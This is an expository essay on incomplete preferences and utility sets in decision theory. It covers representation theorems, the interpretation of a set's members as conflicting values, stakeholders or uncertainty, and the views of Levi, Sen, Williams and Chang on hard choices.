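# What the members of a utility set stand for: inner value conflict, stakeholders or uncertainty

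## What is a utility set, and what does the mathematics leave open?

A person's preferences are incomplete when, for at least one pair of options, they regard neither as at least as good as the other. Economists and philosophers usually describe such preferences with a utility set, which economists also call a multi-utility representation. A utility set is a collection of utility functions, each of which gives every option a number, higher for better options. One option is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high a number.

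That definition leaves open what the functions represent. On the conflict reading, they are values that one person holds but has not decided how to weigh. On the stakeholder reading, they are the preferences of different people. On the uncertainty reading, at most one is correct and someone does not know which. A person torn between two careers, a mediator between two neighbours and a doctor guessing at the wishes of an unconscious patient could all write down the same two functions, but they would need to find out different things next, and probably to act differently.

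### Preferences with gaps in them

The basic notion is weak preference, "at least as good as", and theorists usually define the other preference relations from it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Someone strictly prefers A to B if A is at least as good as B for them and B is not at least as good as A. They are indifferent if each is at least as good as the other. A and B are incomparable if neither is at least as good as the other. Completeness is the axiom that no two options are incomparable.

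Completeness is a strong axiom. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) describes a patient choosing between two treatments. One is expected to give 20 more years of life at 70 percent quality, the other 15 years at 90 percent. The patient doesn't know at what rate to trade length of life against quality. Multiplying years by quality favors the longer life, 14 to 13.5, but this only helps a patient who already accepts the rate that the multiplication assumes.

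Completeness has been doubted since John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility its axioms. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) notes that they thought it "very dubious" whether the idealisation was appropriate. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, argued that all the axioms are inaccurate as descriptions of real people, but that completeness is also hard to accept as an ideal. Many philosophers now agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, they think rationality constrains the judgements people have but doesn't require them to have a judgement in the first place. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in asking for something weaker, that it be possible to fill the gaps in a person's preferences without breaking the other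 rules.

Most of the mathematics concerns lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, and its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences over lotteries are complete and meet a few further axioms, described below, there is a single utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The only changes to the function that preserve this are multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Without completeness, no single function can represent the preferences, because any two numbers can be compared and so a ranking by numbers would rank every pair of lotteries.

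### Two functions and four options

Here is a small utility set. It has two members, u₁ and u₂, and they score four options as follows.

| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| A+ | 11 | 1 |

Under the unanimity rule, one option is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high a score. A scores higher than B on u₁ but lower on u₂, so the two are incomparable. A and C are incomparable for the same reason, and so are B and C.

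A and B are incomparable rather than tied, as A+ shows. A+ scores one point more than A by both functions, so it beats A. If A and B were equally good, A+ would have to beat B as well. But it does not: it gets 11 against B's 0 by u₁ and only 1 against 10 by u₂. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. A slight improvement to one option is enough to break indifference, whereas incomparability can survive a much larger one. Here A would have to gain ten points by u₂ to draw level with B on that function.

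Under the unanimity rule, an option can be incomparable with each of two others and still lose to a lottery between them. In the table, C is incomparable with both A and B. But a fair coin flip between A and B has an expected score of 5 by each function, and C scores 4 by each, so C loses to the coin flip. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) points out that a rival theory by Manzini and Mariotti contains an axiom that forbids this pattern.

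The coin need not be fair. A lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise scores 10p by u₁ and 10 − 10p by u₂, so it is at least as good as C when p is between 0.4 and 0.6, and incomparable with C for any other p. An observer who could ask the person about enough hypothetical choices might find these two thresholds, but could learn almost nothing else about u₁ and u₂.

### The representation theorem

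So far, we have started with the utility functions and derived the preferences from them. The interesting problem is to start with only the preferences, including their gaps, and determine when a utility set exists that reproduces them.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, gave the answer that most later work builds on. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, restates it along with its axioms. Write p ≽ q for "p is at least as good as q", where p and q are lotteries. There are three requirements:

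- The relation is a preorder. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, and if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- It satisfies independence. For any third lottery r and any probability α strictly between 0 and 1, p ≽ q holds exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r. Mixing the same thing into both sides, in the same proportion, changes nothing.
- It is continuous. If a sequence of lotteries p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on approaches p, another sequence approaches q, and each pₙ is at least as good as the matching qₙ, then p ≽ q.

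A relation over lotteries has these three properties if and only if there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that p ≽ q exactly when every u in U has at least as high an expected value under p as under q. The original theorem allows any compact metric space of outcomes, which covers every finite set of outcomes and many infinite ones. The axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's without completeness.

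The mathematics relies most heavily on the independence axiom, which is plausible only because the mixing here is probabilistic. McCarthy and colleagues remark that few people's tastes would satisfy it for mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar. Someone may prefer milk to sugar on its own but still prefer sugar in coffee. A lottery gives the person one outcome or the other, never a blend, so an ingredient common to both sides is less likely to change how the person ranks the other two.

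Continuity rules out a utility set of this kind for anyone who gives one value absolute priority over another, even though their preferences are complete and not confused. Suppose someone ranks options by u₁ and uses u₂ only to break ties. They prefer C to every lottery between A and B in which the chance of A is below 40 percent, because C has the higher u₁. At exactly 40 percent, C and the lottery tie on u₁, and the lottery scores 6 on u₂ to C's 4. The person's preference therefore jumps from C to the lottery at that point, which violates continuity.

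The proof in *Multiperson Utility* is geometric and uses a method that McCarthy and colleagues trace to Shapley and Baucells (1998). It represents each lottery as a point in space and each preference as an arrow from the worse lottery to the better one. Independence means that only the arrow's direction matters, not its starting place or length. Transitivity means that two improvements laid end to end make another improvement. The directions of improvement therefore form a convex cone, a set that contains the sum of any two of its members and every positive multiple of each. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its edges.

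Any direction outside the cone is a change that the person does not regard as an improvement. For each such direction, a standard theorem guarantees a plane through the origin with the cone on one side and the direction strictly on the other. A plane with a positive side defines a linear function, and a linear function on lotteries is an expected utility. The plane therefore gives a utility function that never falls along an improvement but does fall along the chosen direction. If we collect one such function for every direction outside the cone, the changes that lower none of them are exactly those inside the cone, as the theorem requires.

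The proof builds one function for each change that the preferences fail to endorse. This usually gives infinitely many functions, although two would have been enough in the running example. The proof doesn't refer to values, people or hypotheses, so the idea that the members of U represent any of these has to come from outside the proof.

The theorem holds for any finite number of outcomes, but it can fail when there are infinitely many. Leonetti shows that, for lotteries with finitely many possible results, the representation still exists if the set of outcomes is countably infinite, but can fail for any uncountable set. McCarthy and colleagues prove a more general failure of this kind for a weaker continuity axiom, and offer an additional axiom that restores the result. Where the representation fails, there may be no utility set to interpret.

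### One function or many

Aumann's paper, the first systematic treatment, looked for something more modest than a utility set, namely a single function that gives p a higher expected score than q whenever the person strictly prefers p, and equal scores whenever the person is indifferent between them. In the example, u₁ + u₂ is such a function. It gives A+ 12 points, A and B 10 each, and C 8, so it correctly puts A+ above A. But it also puts A level with B and above C, though the person made neither judgement.

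Such a function is useful for choosing because, as Evren notes, following Aumann, any available option that scores highest on it is maximal, meaning that no other available option beats it. It also makes concrete Jeffrey's demand that gaps be fillable, since u₁ + u₂ is one consistent way of filling them. But an observer cannot tell from a single function where the gaps were. Other sums, such as u₁ + 5u₂, respect the same preferences and fill the gaps differently. The whole set does characterise the relation, which is why interest moved from Aumann's single function to sets.

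Shapley and Baucells represented preferences with utility sets six years before Dubra and colleagues. Their result covers every case with finitely many outcomes. It also covers some infinite cases under a technical condition, which Dubra and colleagues criticised because no plain axiom about preferences seemed to correspond to it. The title of Shapley and Baucells's paper presents the theory as one about several people. Later authors interpret the 2004 theorem of Dubra and colleagues in other ways, but the preferences are mathematically the same under each interpretation. Leonetti describes it as being about one decision maker who is unsure about his future tastes or attitudes to risk. Evren compares the same decision maker to a coalition of individuals who respect the Pareto rule, under which a coalition ranks one option above another when nobody in it is worse off and somebody is better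 off.

Evren does try to distinguish two interpretations. In a set of the 2004 kind, a member may give two options the same score even when one is strictly preferred. For example, a lottery with a 40 percent chance of A and a 60 percent chance of B scores 4 under u₁ and 6 under u₂, so the unanimity rule ranks it strictly above C, even though u₁ scores the two equally. Evren's own theorem concerns sets in which every member gives a strictly higher score to whatever is strictly preferred. He suggests that such a set more naturally represents one decision maker with several selves, because each function then matches a pattern of behaviour the person might follow, at least when the available lotteries form a convex set.

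This idea seems to offer little evidence for any reading, though it is appealing. The two kinds of set differ in what happens exactly at the boundary, at a probability of 0.4 as opposed to 0.4001, and no finite list of choices could establish what happens there. A real committee could also require that every member be strictly better off before it calls one option better. A group of people would then have the kind of set that Evren associates with a single mind.

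### What the preferences fix

Two different utility sets can represent the same preferences. The theorem's uniqueness clause specifies how different they can be, and the whole debate about what their members stand for depends on it.

The clause is easiest to build one operation at a time. If x is at least as good as y, then x scores at least as high as y on every function in the set.

Multiplying one of the functions by a positive number can change the size of the gap between its scores for x and y but not the sign, so the function still ranks x and y the same way. Adding a constant doesn't change the ranking either, because the constant cancels when the two scores are compared. Each function can have its own multiplier and constant.

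If two members both score x at least as high as y, so do their sum and any weighted average of them. Similarly, if every function in a sequence scores x at least as high as y, and their scores converge to those of a limiting function, then the limiting function does too.

Adding any function that these operations produce to a utility set therefore leaves the preferences unchanged. All the functions they can produce form the closed convex cone generated by the original functions and the constant functions. ("Convex cone" means the same as in the proof, except that we now add and stretch functions instead of directions. "Closed" means that limits are included.) By the uniqueness clause, two utility sets represent the same preferences if and only if they generate the same cone. McCarthy and colleagues give the clause in a general form and explain that the cone is the set of all functions that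 never decrease when the person's situation improves. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, starts from this description and argues that there is no need to pick a family of functions, since the preferences determine the cone directly.

Complete preferences are the familiar special case. If the set contains one function u, its cone consists of all functions au + b with a at least zero. Excluding the constant functions, where a is zero, leaves the classical theorem's freedom to choose the zero and unit of the scale, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. A set can also have many members and still represent complete preferences, for example when they stand for ten people with identical tastes. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2012), in *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities*, note that this happens when all the members are positive rescalings of one another.

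The table below gives two functions that lie in the cone of u₁ and u₂.

| Option | u₁ | u₂ | Average of u₁ and u₂ | Three times u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| A+ | 11 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Adding the average of u₁ and u₂ to the set changes none of the preferences, either over lotteries or over the four options. Where u₁ and u₂ agree, the average agrees with them, and where they disagree, the set already gave no ranking. If the members of the set are people, the average is a third person with moderate views, who puts C last although neither of the others does. The preferences are the same whether or not this person exists.

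Duplicating a member also has no effect. Listing u₂ ninety-nine times and u₁ once gives the same verdicts under the unanimity rule as listing each once, because a ranking must still hold under u₁. On the stakeholder reading, the longer list could represent a village of a hundred with one dissenter. On the uncertainty reading, it could be an attempt to represent a 99 percent credence in u₂ (credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability). The resulting preferences reflect neither the number of residents nor the credence. A hypothesis with a credence of one in a thousand can block a ranking as effectively as one with a credence of one half.

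Tripling u₂ leaves the preferences unchanged. A still beats nothing, A+ still beats only A, and a lottery between A and B is still at least as good as C exactly when p, the probability of A, is from 0.4 to 0.6. (Under the tripled function the lottery scores 30 − 30p and C scores 12, which gives the same upper limit.) But the totals change. With the original scores, A+ has the highest sum, 12. After the tripling, B has the highest, 30, and A+, with 14, comes behind even C, with 16. Anyone who adds up the scores is therefore relying on a comparison between the scales of u₁ and u₂ that the preferences do not supply.

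Asking more questions about lotteries would not show how the functions' scales compare, because the theorem already assumes that every preference over every lottery is known. Lotteries measure strength of preference only within each function. The thresholds at 0.4 and 0.6, for example, fix how far C lies between A and B on each function separately.

The utility set can change when the person fills a gap in their preferences. Suppose they decide that A is at least as good as B. By independence, A is then at least as good as the coin flip between A and B. Since the flip is preferred to C, A must be preferred to C too, so one judgement has settled two comparisons. The functions compatible with the enlarged preferences are the combinations of u₁ and u₂ that give u₁ at least as much weight as u₂, on the original scales. The simplest utility set for them is {u₁, u₁ + u₂}. This set replaces u₂ with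 u₁ + u₂, which is neither of the original values but marks the limit of the weightings that the person still finds acceptable.

The cone of u₁ and u₂ has two edges, and u₁ and u₂ lie on them, so any set that represents the original preferences must include rescaled versions of those two functions, or functions arbitrarily close to them. If a group follows only the Pareto rule, its preferences therefore reveal at least two people or values. But if the group has agreed on even a partial ranking of its members' claims, as in the case just described, one of the edges is a compromise that belongs to no member.

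Danan (2022) gives a general result of this form in *Partial Utilitarianism*. Under his axioms, which include the Pareto principle, a society's utility set consists of weighted sums of individual utilities, with weights drawn from a fixed collection. If the collection contains all possible weights, the society's ranking is the Pareto ranking. Shrinking the collection leaves fewer pairs of options unranked. An outsider who saw only the society's preferences could not infer how many people it had.

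### How economists describe the members

Economists who work with utility sets tend to list several interpretations without choosing among them. Danan and colleagues begin their paper by saying that an individual may have more than one utility function because their preferences are incomplete, because they are uncertain about their own tastes, or because several "selves" or "rationales" drive their behaviour. Alternatively, each individual may have a single, definite utility function that a social planner cannot identify, or would find too costly to identify. Danan's later presentation gives much the same list and adds decision frames, the circumstances of a choice that affect what people pick without affecting what they get. Leonetti mentions future tastes, a decision maker who is really several agents, and a car buyer comparing price, fuel efficiency, safety and style.

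Most of these fit one of the three readings. The selves, the rationales and the car buyer's criteria fit the conflict reading, and Leonetti's several agents fit the stakeholder reading. Uncertain tastes and the planner's ignorance both fit the uncertainty reading, but the owner of the preferences lacks the knowledge in the first case and an observer lacks it in the second. This difference matters a good deal for learning the set, because an observer can ask the owner, who may have nobody to ask.

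Plain incompleteness, the first item on Danan and colleagues' list, does not obviously fit any of the readings. It suggests a more minimal view, on which the person's preferences simply have gaps and the utility functions only record them. The uniqueness clause makes that view defensible. The view is also compatible with much of the conflict reading, since the gaps may well come from unsettled values. Isaac Levi's theory of unresolved conflict develops that idea.

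The relation can also be a moral ranking, which need not be anyone's personal preference. For example, Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, apply the same framework to comparisons of social welfare between populations of different sizes. Sets of probabilities, by contrast, represent incomplete beliefs about what will happen, which Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, distinguish from indecisiveness in tastes.

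Danan and colleagues want one theory to cover every item on their list, so they adopt a neutral term, "indeterminate" utility, and treat the set as the utility functions that the individual may have. Their theory also gives each option an interval of possible utility levels, which the preferences alone don't determine. In the example, A's interval runs from 0 to 10, while C's is the single number 4, which makes C look like the one option whose value is known. Adding 100 to every score that u₂ gives changes no preference, but A's interval now runs from 10 to 100 and C's from 4 to 104, so C has become the less certain of the two. The intervals mean nothing until someone settles whether u₂ has its original zero point or the new one, and that depends on what u₂ is.

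## What if the members are one person's conflicting values?

Suppose options A, B and C in the earlier table are jobs, and the person choosing cares about how interesting the work is (u₁) and how much time it leaves for their family (u₂). A is a research post (10 and 0), B is a part-time job near home (0 and 10), and C is an office job that is middling on both (4 and 4). After weeks of thought, the person still can't say how much interesting work an evening at home is worth, and all three employers want an answer by Friday.

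In *Hard Choices* (1986), the philosopher Isaac Levi argued that people often have to choose before they have balanced their conflicting values. He rejected the prevailing account, which assumed that a person always has one overall ranking of their values and so no unresolved conflict. He also argued that a rational act need only be "admissible", which is less demanding than being the best.

### Levi on unresolved conflict

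Levi starts from what he calls value commitments. *Value Structures* (1986), a chapter of the book, lists moral principles, professional obligations, economic interests, political loyalties and personal ideals as examples. A value commitment limits how a person may evaluate their options, but usually allows more than one way. Levi's example is Jones, who owes Smith money and believes in repaying debts. Jones must rank paying in cash above not paying, and paying by check above not paying. The commitment leaves open how cash compares with a check, which is different from making them equally good.

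When commitments conflict, as the job seeker's do, Levi advises suspending judgement between them. The job seeker keeps both commitments and treats any way of evaluating the jobs as permissible unless they have ruled it out. These permissible evaluations form a utility set, and each one is a possible resolution of the conflict.

Strictly speaking, then, the members are better described as weightings of values than as values. Few people who care about their family would think it permissible to give family time no weight at all, as u₁ does. If the job seeker had decided that interest deserves between a quarter and three quarters of the weight, even the most extreme members of the set would be compromises. For simplicity, the examples below treat u₁ and u₂ themselves as permissible.

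Ignorance of the facts can also produce a set of this kind. Levi's chapter *Uncertainty as a Source of Conflict* (1986) describes a physician who believes that abortion is wrong except when it prevents the mother's death or serious physical harm to her. The physician doesn't know whether this mother will die if the pregnancy continues, and so doesn't know which option the commitment requires. Medical knowledge would settle the matter, whereas the job seeker could know everything about all three jobs and still be unable to decide.

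Levi's most distinctive claim is that a permissible function is neither true nor false. Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, argues for this mainly for probabilities, and holds that similar considerations apply to expected utilities. To apply the argument to the jobs, suppose u₁ and u₂ were rival hypotheses about what the jobs are really worth. Someone unsure which was true would have credence x in u₁ and 1 − x in u₂, and could use those weights to average the two functions into one that ranks every job. But this contradicts the assumption that they were still in suspense. A range of credences would not help, because it would replace the two functions with a range of averages.

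The argument is much stronger for probabilities than for values. If someone has credence x in one estimate of the chance of rain and 1 − x in another, probability theory requires their overall credence in rain to be the weighted average of the two estimates. No similar law requires someone with divided beliefs about value to average the values. They could reject averaging, and it needs a common scale for u₁ and u₂, which the preferences don't supply. So Levi has described a coherent alternative to the view that the right weights are a hidden truth, but he hasn't refuted that view.

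In the book's opening chapter, *Moral Struggle* (1986), Levi compares gaps in our knowledge of good and evil to gaps in science, and says that inquiry can fill both. But if no weighting is true, it isn't obvious what inquiry into values would discover. The best answer is probably that inquiry changes the person's commitments. For example, the job seeker might talk to people who have done both kinds of work, and come to reject some weightings that had seemed permissible.

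### Maximal and E-admissible options

Let S be the set of available options and U the set of permissible functions, where u(x) is the expected utility of x if x is a lottery. Theorists have proposed two main rules for choosing from S.

- An option x in S is maximal if there is no y in S such that u(y) ≥ u(x) for every u in U and u(y) > u(x) for at least one.
- An option x in S is E-admissible if there is some u in U such that u(x) ≥ u(y) for every y in S.

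(The E stands for "expectation". In *Choice and Foreknowledge* (1986), Levi states the same idea for evaluations in general and calls the options "V-admissible".)

An option is maximal if, for each rival, some function in the set scores it at least as high as that rival, even if the function differs from rival to rival. An option is E-admissible if a single function scores it at least as high as every rival. All three jobs are maximal, because A is best by u₁, B is best by u₂, and C beats A by u₂ and B by u₁. Only A and B are E-admissible, because C isn't best by either function. C isn't best by any weighted average of the two functions either. If u₁ gets weight w, A scores 10w and B scores 10 − 10w, and one of these is always at least 5, which is more than C scores.

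Apart from ties, every E-admissible option is maximal. If an option ties with a rival for best by one function and does worse than that rival by another, it is E-admissible, but the unanimity rule ranks the rival above it.

If the office job's score rises to 6 on both counts, it still isn't best by u₁ or by u₂, but it is best by their equal average, where it scores 6 and the others 5. Whether it is E-admissible therefore depends on whether the average belongs to U. The uniqueness clause guarantees that adding the average to U changes none of the preferences, and adding it doesn't affect which options are maximal. So the preferences don't always determine which options are E-admissible.

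Levi settles this by requiring the set to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. He thinks a person who hasn't resolved the conflict should not rule out any of these averages. This is plausible when the members are one person's conflicting values, because giving work and family equal weight is an obvious way to resolve the conflict. Convexity also removes a difficulty about scales. Tripling u₂ changes which weighting counts as "equal", but the full collection of weightings yields the same rankings as before.

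Levi calls an intermediate option "second worst" if, by both functions, it lies closer to the worst option than to the best. He says that, with a convex set, these are exactly the intermediate options that fail to be E-admissible. This isn't quite right, because other intermediate options can fail too. A job that scored 9 for interest and 0.5 for family time would not be second worst, yet no weighting ranks it first. With A and B as the alternatives, an intermediate job is E-admissible exactly when its two scores add up to at least 10.

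Under E-admissibility, the job seeker can't work out which jobs are admissible by comparing them two at a time. If only A and C are on offer, both are admissible, because C is best by u₂. The same goes for B and C. But when all three are on offer, C is inadmissible. The job seeker's choices therefore violate consistency conditions that many economists impose. Levi accepts this awkward consequence but thinks maximality is worse, since it would permit an option that isn't best under any permissible way of resolving the conflict.

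Someone might still want C as a hedge, because it isn't a disaster for either value, though it is never the best job. The usual answer is that a fair coin flip between A and B beats C. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, including Levi, study the corresponding problem for sets of probabilities. They show that the two rules agree whenever a person can randomise freely among the options and the set is convex and includes its boundary. They also give an example in which part of the boundary is missing and the rules disagree even with randomising. For the job seeker, the disagreement depends on whether the coin flip is a real alternative. Either result leaves them in a job that scores 0 on something they care about, and the flip appeals only to someone who accepts that a gamble should be judged on each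 value by its average score.

### Choosing among the admissible options

E-admissibility leaves the job seeker with both A and B. Levi then lets them use further criteria to choose between the two. As Schervish and colleagues note, his theory is lexicographic, meaning that the job seeker applies these criteria only to options that are already E-admissible. One such criterion is security, which favors the option whose worst result is least bad. If the research post depends on a grant that might end and the part-time job doesn't, the job seeker may take B for that reason.

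The order matters because a rule that applied security from the start, ranking each job by its lowest score, would pick C, whose lowest score is 4, while each of the others has a lowest score of 0. The result would also depend on the arbitrary zero point of each scale. Adding 100 to every u₂ score would raise A's lowest score to 10 but leave B's at 0 and C's at 4, so the rule would pick A instead.

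If the job seeker chooses B on grounds of security, the conflict remains. They have not decided that family time matters more, and it would be wrong to infer that from the choice.

The conflict also doesn't give the job seeker contradictory duties. Bas van Fraassen had argued that unresolved conflict is incompatible with a standard principle of deontic logic, the logic of obligation. The principle is that two acts can't both be obligatory if a person can't do both. In *Dilemmas* (1986), Levi replies that the two are compatible. On his account, the job seeker ought to take A or B and may take either, but isn't obliged to take one in particular.

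### Not yet ranked, or not rankable

The economist Amartya Sen also insisted that people must often act before they have finished judging. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he calls this "decisional inescapability". He distinguishes two ways a ranking can be incomplete. Tentative incompleteness means a person has not yet ranked two options, though more thought or information might enable them to. Assertive incompleteness means they have judged the two unrankable.

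Levi's account requires that the incompleteness be tentative, or at least that it might be. It treats each permissible function as a way the conflict might be resolved, so resolution must be possible. If someone has concluded that there is no rate of exchange between interesting work and family time, their values conflict just as much, but the weightings between u₁ and u₂ no longer represent conclusions their deliberation might reach.

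That weakens the case against C. It was excluded because it would lose however the person resolved the conflict, but this person expects no resolution. Maximality, the rule Sen favored, seems to suit them better, because it rules out a job only when a clearly better one is available. A broader conflict reading could therefore allow both kinds of incompleteness, but anyone using it would need to keep track of which kind a person has.

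Evidence that a gap is tentative does not favor the conflict reading over the uncertainty reading, because a person waiting to learn which job they would enjoy also has a gap that might close.

### Are there several selves?

Economists often model conflict within a person as disagreement among several selves or rationales. An early example is Kenneth May's *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954). May asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. One was very intelligent, plain and well off, another was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students chose in a cycle, preferring the very intelligent partner to the very good-looking one, the very good-looking one to the rich one, and the rich one to the very intelligent one. May's explanation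 was that they were in effect applying majority rule to intelligence, looks and wealth. Each partner in the cycle beats the next on two of the three criteria.

This differs from the unanimity rule, which can leave pairs unranked but never produces a cycle. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella 2015) covers both rules. It groups the utility functions into coalitions and ranks p at least as high as q if every coalition contains some function by which p does at least as well. If each function is a "self", p ranks at least as high as q unless all the selves in some coalition strictly prefer q. When every coalition has one member, the result is the unanimity rule. May's students fit the case in which the coalitions are the three possible pairs of criteria. Any two of these pairs share a criterion. This overlap is the condition that Hara and colleagues find for continuous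 preferences to be complete but not necessarily transitive.

In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (2002), Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler modelled a person who has several rankings and, rather than combining them by a vote, chooses from each menu the option that comes first in one of them. The ranking can change from menu to menu. They asked how many rankings it takes to account for all the person's choices.

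With N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough to account for a person's choices, however erratic they are. The proof starts with an option z that the person does not choose when all N are available, and gives each of the other N − 1 options a ranking that puts it first and z second. If the person picks something other than z from a menu, the ranking headed by that option accounts for the choice. If they pick z, at least one other option must be missing from the menu, and the ranking headed by a missing option puts z ahead of everything that remains. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler also proved that the share of possible choice patterns that need all N − 1 rankings approaches 100 percent as N grows.

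So being able to describe someone's choices with several selves is no evidence that they have several selves. It would be some evidence if a few rankings accounted for choices among many options, and stronger evidence if someone had identified those rankings without looking at the choices. May's experiment meets the second condition fairly well, because he built the three criteria into the descriptions and all 17 cycles ran in the direction that voting by criteria predicts. This is evidence that the students cared about intelligence, looks and wealth, but they could care about all three without having a separate part of the mind for each.

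Neuroscience doesn't seem to provide evidence of inner selves with exact utility functions either. The economist Nuno Martins accepts that different brain circuits may bring several conflicting orderings into a choice. But he argues that a circuit would produce a complete and unique ordering only if it were a closed system, and that the research gives no evidence that stable circuits of this kind exist. A self with its own exact utility function would have to be something like such a circuit.

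The conflict reading doesn't require a separate part of the mind for each utility function. Levi says that people are committed to sets of permissible functions even if they don't consciously represent them that way, and his convexity requirement puts infinitely many weightings into the set. Since nobody has infinitely many selves, the functions don't each stand for a self but together summarise what a person's commitments allow.

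### Williams: no fact about the weights

J. R. G. Williams also holds that the weights are open, but for a different reason. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* (2016), Williams follows John Broome in treating value conflict as a kind of indeterminacy. On this view, there is no fact about exactly how much one value counts against another, just as there is no fact about how many hairs a man must lose to be bald.

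Williams's example is a choice between giving to an arts charity, which would do 20 units of good for the arts, and a homeless charity, which would do 25 units of good by relieving suffering. Suppose the correct weight for the arts lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and no weight in that range is determinately right. At 0.4 the homeless charity wins 15 to 8, and at 0.6 the arts charity wins 12 to 10. Adding one point to the arts charity's weighted score doesn't settle the choice, since the homeless charity still wins 15 to 9 at the lower weight.

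To support the reduction, he takes three features that Ruth Chang has identified in hard choices and looks for them in cases where values don't conflict. First, small improvements don't settle a hard choice. Second, either option is permissible, but choosing one binds the person to resolve similar cases the same way. Third, the person keeps wondering whether they chose correctly, which Williams connects with angst.

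His test case is a woman, Alpha, who is about to enter a machine that will scramble her mind and body. It will be indeterminate whether the person who comes out, Omega, is Alpha. Alpha will receive some goods now, and must decide whether Beta or Omega will do forced labour to pay for them. Beta is certainly someone else, but Omega would have to work twice as hard for twice as long. If Alpha is Omega, she should pay for her own goods. If she isn't, Beta should do the work, because Beta would suffer less. The problem remains even if Beta is let off an hour early, and Alpha may well agonise afterwards over whether she did wrong. Yet the difficulty comes from personal identity, not from a trade-off between values.

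The parallel is good, but it doesn't show that the conflict is really indeterminacy. Any utility set whose members disagree by a wide enough margin makes a choice insensitive to small improvements, whatever the members represent. The features that could separate the two accounts are lasting doubt and binding, which both concern what happens after the choice.

Williams gives an argument for binding that he credits to Chang. Suppose the job seeker is offered B or A+, the slightly improved research post that scores 11 and 1. They take B, then accept an offer to swap it for the ordinary research post A. Each step was permissible by itself, but they have ended up with A when they could have had A+. Binding prevents this. With weight w on u₁, B does at least as well as A+ only if w is at most 0.45, while A does at least as well as B only if w is at least 0.5. Taking B commits the job seeker to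 a weight of at most 0.45, so they can't consistently accept the swap.

Levi's rule for a single choice contains nothing like this, because choosing B leaves the permissible set unchanged. A defender of Levi could apply the rule to whole plans. Taking B and then swapping it for A is worse by every function than taking A+, so someone who foresaw both offers would reject that plan. This doesn't protect someone surprised by the second offer. But it is not obvious that such a person has been irrational, and Williams himself says he has no off-the-cuff opinion about whether choices bind.

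Lasting doubt seems to me the harder case for Williams. On his theory, a person who acts on one weighting commits themselves to judging that it is correct, so they should think they acted rightly. Williams answers that they also know they plumped for that judgement without grounds, and that a peer could equally well have plumped for the opposite. The method is therefore unreliable, and they keep being tempted to reopen the question. This answer is ingenious, but Levi can explain more simply that the job seeker still doubts because the choice did not resolve the conflict.

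Chang objects that indeterminacy would make hard choices too easy. If there is no fact about whether Herbert is bald, someone who has to sort him into the "bald" or "not bald" pile can toss a coin and forget about it. Williams replies that the example is misleading because nothing depends on the answer. When someone's forced labour depends on it, a coin toss seems callous. This is a fair reply to the example, but it doesn't show that the job seeker's problem is the same as Alpha's, because the job seeker may be able to change what they care about, while Alpha can't decide whether she will be Omega.

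### Chang: options on a par

Chang's own view is that the options in a hard choice are comparable. *Hard Choices* (Chang 2017), which shares its title with Levi's book, argues that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Chang explains this relation in terms of evaluative differences. If one option is better, the difference between them favors that option. If they are equally good, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, the difference is greater than zero but favors neither. For example, a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie may both be delicious, but in such different ways that it is natural to describe them as on a par.

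A utility set represents parity and incomparability in the same way, as a pair of options on which the functions disagree. Chang therefore has to show that the disagreement means parity. Her main argument is that people make hard choices about careers, homes and marriages as rational agents. If the options were incomparable, people could not reach a conclusion through practical reasoning about how they relate, and could only pick one arbitrarily. In her view, such a choice would lie outside rational agency altogether.

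One reply, from Levi's theory, is that practical reason can reach conclusions about a set of options without comparing every pair. The job seeker can rule out C, conclude that A and B are both admissible, and then apply further considerations such as security. Chang anticipates the related suggestion that choosing an option is rational as long as it is no worse than the alternative. She says this holds only when "not worse" is a conclusion of practical reason rather than a sign that practical reason has failed. But to be E-admissible, an option must be best by a weighting that the person still finds permissible after reflection, which is a stronger condition than having no better alternative.

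Chang also describes how people move past a hard choice. When the reasons the world supplies are on a par, a person can commit to a feature of one option, such as the financial security of a legal career, and thereby create a new reason to choose it. The person may then have most reason, all things considered, to become a lawyer. They can also drift into law because it is the easiest path, which is rational too but creates no such reason. Chang compares committing to stipulating the meaning of a word, where the act of stipulating gives the word that meaning.

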